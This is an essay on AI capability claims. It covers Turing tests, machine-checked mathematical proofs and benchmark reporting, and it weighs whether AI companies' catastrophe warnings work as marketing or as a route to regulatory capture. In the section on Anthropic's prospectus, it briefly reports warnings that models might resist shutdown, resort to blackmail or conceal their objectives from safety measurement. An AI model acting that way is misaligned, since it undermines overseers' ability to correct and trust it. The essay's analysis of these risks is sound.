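The comment opens with Turing's test. In a March 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. But the researchers had told the model to play a particular character, and without this instruction it convinced fewer than half of the interrogators. The researchers also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, slightly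 more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable system that had not been told to play a character.

Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in ELIZA even when they knew how simple it was. Researchers call this tendency to read a mind into fluent text the ELIZA effect. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans, and 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some degree of experience. People who used ChatGPT more tended to attribute more experience to it. Using it may create that impression, or people who already have the impression may enjoy using it more. The survey predates today's models.

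Bender and Bubeck agreed that this is a problem. Their moderator mentioned an article that described chatbot therapists as "stressed" after hearing about people's traumas. Bender said such beliefs lead people to make bad decisions, and Bubeck wanted a better vocabulary. But Bubeck's own method relies on a person talking to a model and judging its depth, and the ELIZA effect makes that kind of evidence unreliable. The argument from achievement is much stronger when a computer can check the achievement, because style doesn't affect the result.

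### Problems that nobody had solved

Early in 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's proofs were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, though experts found a mistake in one that the company had been confident about. In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The research institute Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath* (2026), said this showed that AI could contribute significantly to research mathematics, but left open how often.

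Epoch's best-known test, FrontierMath, consists of unpublished problems whose authors know the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, or 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The two tests weren't quite the same, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the hardest tier to 43. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That access can't explain much of the result, because a score of 98% on 43 problems means Astra failed only one, so it must have solved nearly all of the problems that Epoch kept from OpenAI.

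These problems still had known answers. To test models on unsolved problems, Epoch asked Bloom to choose from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He picked 68 that he considered difficult and interesting enough that a person who solved one could publish the solution in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

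According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. The Lean requirement makes this a hard test. The May disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while formalising it.

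In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and Astra made 172 attempts at other problems without solving any. A report that covers only the successes can therefore be accurate and still greatly understate the cost. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, it gave no figure for the problems it had spent money on without solving.

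Epoch AI concluded in September that such breakthroughs were real but still uncommon. By 29 October, its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. The models Epoch tested had no training data from after June, so the solutions they found can't have come from that data.

### The October manuscripts

OpenAI published most of this model's work on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts that cover 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown that allows for failures:

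| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Groups of results published | 372 | 9% |
| Claimed as full solutions | about 234 | 6% |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The last row may include some partial solutions. The overall success rate of 9% is extraordinary for problems that had defeated mathematicians, and Leech and colleagues call it "insanely impressive". They also point out that OpenAI's announcement a month earlier had implied a rate of 45%, five times as high.

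OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one argument had a wrong sign and two other papers depended on it. It repaired fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the majority that had no Lean proof, and wants OpenAI to publish its failures too.

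Significance is harder to check than correctness. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed certain questions itself, because they are so specific that nobody at OpenAI would have thought of them. If so, some problems may have been unsolved only because nobody had tried them. That can't be true of the famous problems in the release or, given Bloom's 68, of the Erdős problems.

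### November and December 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium problems. One is to determine whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation and whether it rules out massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of the first part; the second remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, which OpenAI had convened, accepted the proof on 10 November. They checked that the proof's million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not shared.

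On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, ran the 17 million lines through several independent checkers and certified both the proof and the statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof by then. Its rules, which International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*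 summarises, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Anthropic's proof had passed three independent machine checks, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full human review.

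### What a verified proof shows about understanding

These results rule out recall of the solutions. Making enormous numbers of guesses and keeping the one that the checker accepts can't be enough either, because a 100-step proof with ten sensible moves at each step has 10^100 paths to try. The model must have some way of telling which moves are promising, and it must work on problems unlike those in its training data. Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six of its attempts, which would be very unlikely by luck. On the compression account, this is good evidence that these models contain something that matches the structure of the mathematics.

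The models had human work to build on, though. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, which extends Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his account that he found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work on whole numbers, and that Claude worked out the crucial details. He has not published his prompts or computing costs, so nobody else can tell how much of the idea was his. The October results depended less on human guidance, if OpenAI is right that one agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt each.

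People can also have a proof without understanding it. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand parts of his own proof. When he asked Claude to write it out in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI's proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture has simplified the work of number theorist Dongryul Kim, but he told the *Financial Times* that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, who said that mathematicians need to know both that a result is true and why.

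This looks like the opaque understanding that Queloz and Beckmann expected models to have, but it would also fit a system with many effective heuristics and no grasp of the whole. Researchers would have to trace the internal computations behind such a proof to tell which explanation is right, and nobody has done so.

In December, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and other outside researchers noticed that an OpenAI computer science paper contained the solution to a harder problem than the one it was about. The Ukrainian outlet Fraza, citing *New Scientist*, reports that the model had not been working on the harder problem. Mathematicians who understand their own proofs often see what else those proofs settle, so this is some evidence that the model missed the significance of its work, although nobody seems to have asked the model whether it had noticed.

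### How results grow into larger claims

OpenAI's announcement of Astra also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that gives a model its tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The higher score describes what a customer could achieve with the model and the right software, while ARC Prize uses the lower one to compare models. OpenAI's phrase "saturates ARC-AGI-3" leaves readers to assume that the model reached 99.9% on its own. Even the lower score is remarkable, because no leading model had scored above 1% in March.

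Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which models repair real software. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and that many tests rejected correct repairs, which lowers them. People can also exaggerate the results of such an audit. OpenAI found faults in at least 59.4% of the problems it examined, but it examined only the 138 that models often failed. This establishes faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

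Claims can also exaggerate an achievement by leaving out other people's work. OpenAI said its ten August results solved problems whose main result nobody had advanced for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In September Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, another Millennium problem. OpenAI denied it (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). The same month Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped to discover" may still be accurate, but it doesn't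 indicate how much was already known.

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, decided which results were worth publishing and classified 63% of them as full solutions. It published prompts for only ten. Epoch's Erdős test better shows how often a model succeeds because its rules, budget and failures are public, though Epoch can run it only on models that companies let it use.

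A true figure may also measure the wrong thing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that when programmers used AI, coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each unit of activity would lead to less than half as many releases as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it, however fast a model writes the code, so the gap doesn't show that the code was bad. Mathematicians who have to read 722 manuscripts have a similar problem.

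### Sceptics who accept the results

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. Its central distinction is between progress in methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, which have to change how they work. A model may therefore double its benchmark score in a month but take years to change a hospital. The argument doesn't depend on whether models understand anything, so a model finding a mathematical proof would not refute it. The forecast of slow change would be wrong if large parts of the economy reorganised around AI within a few years.

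In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, more like printing, markets and bureaucracies than intelligent agents. The price of wheat summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't think the market understands wheat. Farrell and his colleagues think a model similarly lets people use knowledge that others have written down.

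Caraiani's remark that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in many ways a victory for human mathematics fits this view, since the proof uses structures that people built. But nobody had written down whether the hypothesis was true. Farrell and colleagues could reasonably answer that a market also produces prices that no trader knew beforehand. Still, if a cultural technology can produce discoveries as new as this proof, calling a model a cultural technology gives no reason to expect a limit on what it can do.

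Claims by Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun can be tested more directly against the record of 2026. Marcus, a psychologist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which has failed as a forecast of what such systems could do. He also recommended combining neural networks with symbolic systems that follow explicit rules. Lean is such a system, so the verified proofs give his advice some support, although most of the October results came without a Lean proof.

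LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that a model which produces one token at a time must go wrong in long answers because small errors compound, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If each line of a formal proof had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a million-line proof would have about a one in 10^43 chance of being correct, yet models have produced proofs of that length which pass every check. The argument assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, but a model that works with a checker can find and rewrite faulty lines. LeCun's broader claim, that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, depends on their poor grasp of the physical world, which proofs don't test.

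Some people who weren't sceptics also expected too little. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested in October 2026 that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Bubeck said in 2025 that mathematicians would not accept a model's breakthrough until people could fully understand it. The Lean community accepted this one in a day, though Bubeck may still be right about the profession as a whole, given the Clay Institute's rules.

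Other sceptical claims have held up better. Models still make confident errors, as the withdrawn manuscripts show. The most famous result of the year also depended on a mathematician who had prepared for it since childhood. Success in mathematics may transfer poorly to fields such as medicine, where no program can check the answers as Lean checks a proof. The doctor with the pregnant patient therefore learns little from these proofs about whether to trust the same model's advice.

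## Risk warnings as advertising to customers and investors

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to the British magazine Prospect. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

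Coxon had added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Some critics thought the warnings still worked as marketing. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Marx (2026) replied that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) argued that the risks could be real and the warnings could still help sell the technology, whether or not anyone intended them to.

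### How a warning could sell a product

Anyone who warns that a technology could end civilisation also implies that it is extremely powerful. Serazio jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely deal with some work emails. Journalists report threats on that scale, and their reports are read by managers who buy software and investors who fund companies, both of whom want the most powerful technology available.

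The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. For example, someone who warns that social media can control people's minds is repeating roughly what the companies tell advertisers. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna similarly argue that enthusiasts and doomsayers share the false premise that companies are close to building a superhuman mind, and disagree only about whether it would save people or destroy them.

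Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, who were not selling the technology they wrote about. Critics now apply his idea to executives and employees of AI companies as well, adding the claim that the people giving the warnings profit from them. But some of the best-known warnings still come from people with no product to sell. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their book may help AI companies attract investors, but that can hardly be why they wrote it, since they want the companies to stop.

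Warnings of catastrophe usually claim both that AI systems will be very capable and that people may be unable to control them. Capability attracts buyers, but the prospect of losing control puts them off, since no office wants an email assistant that might blackmail its staff. A company that issued warnings only as advertising would do better to talk about capability and not mention loss of control.

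Warnings about jobs fit the mechanism better. Parmy Olson discussed several in an April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in January that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he is right, employers can cut their wage bills by buying AI, so the warning also advertises AI to them. Olson doubts the forecast, citing a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment in the previous three years. Amodei was therefore predicting a sharp break with what most companies had seen, though the survey doesn't refute a forecast about later years.

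### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release its text generator GPT-2 in full because people might misuse it. It released the full model about nine months later. According to Olson, nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the warning can't have been meant to sell one. But OpenAI did need investors. It set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in July. These dates fit the claim that the warning was advertising, but they would also fit if OpenAI was being cautious and happened to need money.

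In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, because the model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The company publicised the decision with a blog post and a slick video while preparing to sell shares. Olson found it hard to judge how much Anthropic was exaggerating, since outsiders couldn't examine the model.

The claim about Mythos is easier to check than the claim about GPT-2. OpenAI was predicting what people would do with a text generator, whereas Anthropic said that its model had found particular software flaws, which the software's makers can confirm or rule out. The failure of the earlier prediction is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the later claim. Anthropic's motives are harder to infer from the restriction. The company gave up sales to everyone outside the group, but it also demonstrated its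 best model to some of the largest companies in the world, which might become very good customers.

### Whether warnings attract customers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people would rather buy from a company that says its technology could kill them. The nearest evidence is research on persuasion. Olson mentions studies going back to the 1940s in which people argued more persuasively when they acknowledged the weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. A company that admits a danger may therefore seem more honest. But the effect may not extend to Anthropic's warnings, which admit far more than a car maker does when it says its car is noisy.

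The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, explained Claude's sales by saying that people who try it themselves then recommend it at work. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This suggests that customers care about how well a model works compared with the alternatives, since fear of AI in general would give them no reason to prefer a newer model to an older one.

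The timing of sales doesn't show whether the warnings worked as advertising. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, which began with the Mythos announcement, and by 45% in the third, which ended with Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed. Most customers couldn't buy Mythos, so although its announcement could have caused the faster growth, the publicity would have had to lead them to buy something else. The later warnings came too late in the third quarter to have had much effect on its revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

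There is better evidence that Anthropic profits from a reputation for safety. The Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News, describes the combination of AI's enormous risk and its potential as in some ways the company's main selling point, and says the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a draft of the prospectus that building safe systems was a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it".

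A company can profit from warning about a danger without exaggerating it. A maker of children's car seats sells more when parents worry about crashes, and the parents are right to worry. Similarly, Anthropic gains if customers believe that AI is dangerous in careless hands and that Anthropic is careful. That gives it the same interest in warning people whether or not the danger is real.

### Whether warnings attract investors

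Suppose that there is a probability q that AI kills everyone, and that a share would be worth V_share and a bond V_bond if it doesn't. Since neither is worth anything to the dead, the ratio of their present values is

(1 − q)V_share / ((1 − q)V_bond) = V_share / V_bond.

As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who is choosing between them and cares only about money can therefore ignore the possibility of extinction and consider how much such a powerful technology might earn. This is a good argument for the critics, and it explains how a warning of extinction could raise the price of a company that might cause it.

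That argument doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which would hurt Anthropic much more than other companies. An accident that killed thousands could bring lawsuits and a ban on its products. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, who thought that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

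Economists could measure the effect of a warning with an event study. They would compare the return on a share on the day of the news, R, with the return they would expect from the market's movement:

abnormal return = R − (α + βR_m).

Here R_m is the market's return that day, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. On 24 November, for instance, Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% while the Nasdaq index fell 1.5%. If α were zero and the shares usually moved twice as much as the index, the market would account for 3 percentage points of the fall, leaving 3.5 unexplained. But Anthropic's shares only began trading on 19 November, so this calculation can't be done for the day Coxon resigned.

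There are only rough estimates of what the company was worth before then. Yeni Şafak puts its valuation at $2 trillion in mid-August, before the resignation. In early October prospective buyers still thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace of development, and the first press reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus mentioned existential risk all appeared between those dates. Any effect they had on the estimates was too small to see. Buyers later lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November.

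The share sale was the largest on record. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A private placement raised another $26 billion. The share price then changed a lot in two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | | Price | Compared with offer price |
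|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Offer price | $83.00 | |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November | First close below the offer price | $81.91 | −1% |
| 3 December | Highest close so far | $121.04 | +46% |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* links the November fall in Anthropic's shares to investors' doubts about AI spending and profits. The shares also slipped the night after their highest close, on a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Neither account cites a safety warning as a cause.

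The demand shows that talk of existential risk did not frighten off enough buyers to matter, but not that it attracted buyers. Some may have been afraid of missing a rare opportunity, as one analyst suggests in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever their index contains, will have bought up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

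Anthropic's leaders had a lot of money at stake. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, and their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they also sold more than 23 million shares, which would have brought in over $1.9 billion.

### What Anthropic told investors

Two days after Coxon's announcement, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how Anthropic's lawyers would list the end of civilisation as a risk. Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. The prospectus it published on 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 pages to risks for its share sale that summer.

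Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. The company warned that its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that it might become less able to measure their safety as they get better at concealing their objectives. It also doubted whether the entire insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

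Some people think these pages prove that the company believes its warnings. An article on the site The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk used to have few drawbacks for Anthropic and set it apart from competitors, whereas a company can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Others see the same pages as more publicity.

But American law requires companies to disclose the risks they face, and a long list also protects them, because shareholders who lose money can't easily claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic had a further reason to include extinction. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus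 left out a risk he talks about in public, shareholders could later ask why.

One can put rough numbers on how little the warning reveals. Suppose that a company which believed it would include it 99% of the time, and that a company which didn't, but whose chief executive had often said it in public, would include it 90% of the time on its lawyers' advice. Finding the warning in the prospectus then multiplies the odds that the company believes it by

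0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1,

which is hardly any change.

How Anthropic presented the risk in its prospectus is more informative. A prospectus is partly meant to sell shares, so if predictions of extinction impressed investors, we would expect this one to contain many. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most control problems as ordinary and plays down the danger "quite a lot". It preferred to talk about its good intentions. The term "Company Purpose", which refers to developing AI for the benefit of humanity, appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

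The founders' letter to shareholders does give critics some support. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," the founders wrote, and anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. This presents the danger as a consequence of the power, as Serazio describes. But most of the risk section is about lawsuits, competition and the cost of computing. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about what investors could lose but little about what everyone else could.

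### Beliefs that came before the products

Sam Altman warned about AI before he had a chatbot to sell, which is evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

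Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. By 2023 they were saying they had left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Their account is weaker evidence than Altman's blog post, because by then they had a product and a reputation to protect.

Altman's early statements count against the idea that he made up the danger to promote ChatGPT, but the warnings may still have had a commercial use. In his email, Altman already gives the danger as a reason to start a laboratory, which needs money and staff. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Serazio never claimed that the people who give the warnings are insincere, so Altman's early statements don't refute his argument.

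### What caution has cost

Acting on a warning can cost a company money, so it is better evidence of what the company believes than the warning alone. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety tests. AI companies depend on new models for much of their revenue, so the delay was probably expensive. *Anthropic Aktie* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, hardly more than two months earlier and almost 20% below its target. The *Journal* blames the lukewarm reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from shelving Astra.

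OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is hard to explain as publicity, because the company had to admit that the model was unreliable. But a company may also withhold a model that ignores instructions because customers would complain and sue, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI feared extinction.

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is even harder to interpret. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in September that Altman had signalled a delay because of growing safety risks. According to *Yeni Şafak*, OpenAI first wants to see how the market receives Anthropic. Both may be true, but only a delay for safety would be evidence that the company makes sacrifices for its beliefs.

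Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February it refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection. It accepted damage to its business for a principle, but that principle concerned how governments use AI, not whether AI might escape human control.

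Anthropic has given up less on the pace of development. Wang and Soni note that it released a new version of its Opus model only ten days after Amodei's essay, and described a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". In one week in July that Anthropic sampled, safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing. Anthropic says that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors, but thezvi's reading is that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Someone who didn't believe the warnings might behave this way, but so might someone who believed them and reasoned that stopping alone would only leave the field to others.

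### What the warnings do to the industry's image

Warnings can impress investors while turning the public against the industry. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Serazio, citing a Pew survey from June 2026, calls AI a deeply unpopular technology.

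These surveys don't show that predictions of extinction caused the concern, because people also worry about their jobs, false information and the electricity that data centres use. To isolate the effect of the warnings, researchers would have to show them to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what they think of AI companies and whether they would use their products.

Unpopularity hurts AI companies' business, whatever its cause. An anti-data-centre movement may have helped the Democrats to win the midterm elections in November, and Anthropic lists local opposition to data centres among the risks to its business. It also told investors that a serious accident with any company's model could set off a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". If warnings of catastrophe make such a backlash more likely, they are a commercially risky way to advertise, unless the companies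 expect to benefit from the regulation.

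## Risk warnings as a means to shape regulation and public attention

A company can benefit from a law that restricts it if the law burdens its competitors more. Some critics therefore think that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get laws that suit them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve them when the rules should restrain them. Other critics think the warnings help the companies by distracting the public from the harm their products already do.

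### Why a company might want to be regulated

Suppose that a new law costs every AI developer $5 million a year, because each needs much the same lawyers, tests and reports whatever its size. For a developer with revenue of $50 million, the cost as a share of revenue is

$5 million / $50 million = 10%,

and for one with revenue of $50 billion it is

$5 million / $50 billion = 0.01%.

The small developer may have to close, and its customers may then switch to the large one, which would have one fewer competitor at very little cost.

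The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the debate to the campaign for Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers stood to profit from the ban. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said the same year that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

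Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). If a financial interest discredits Anthropic's case for regulation, it also discredits Andreessen's opposition to it.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them use Anthropic's models. He also said that Anthropic would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that the California law it had supported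 exempted smaller companies.

The point about customers answers only part of the charge. A start-up that builds a product on Claude is a customer, but one that trains its own model is a competitor, and Anthropic could gain if it left the market. The exemption is a better reply, and anyone can check it in the law.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 2026, sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the main duties as follows.

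| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

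The developer with revenue of $50 million therefore has none of these duties if its models stay below the computing threshold, and only the first two if one of them exceeds it. The usual capture argument doesn't describe this law, though a weaker version might. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, a cost of $5 million would be about 1% of revenue, a hundred times the share that a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay. The legislature also noted that the major developers had already begun to publish such plans voluntarily, so the law adds little work for them, while a rival that has never written a plan has to start from scratch.

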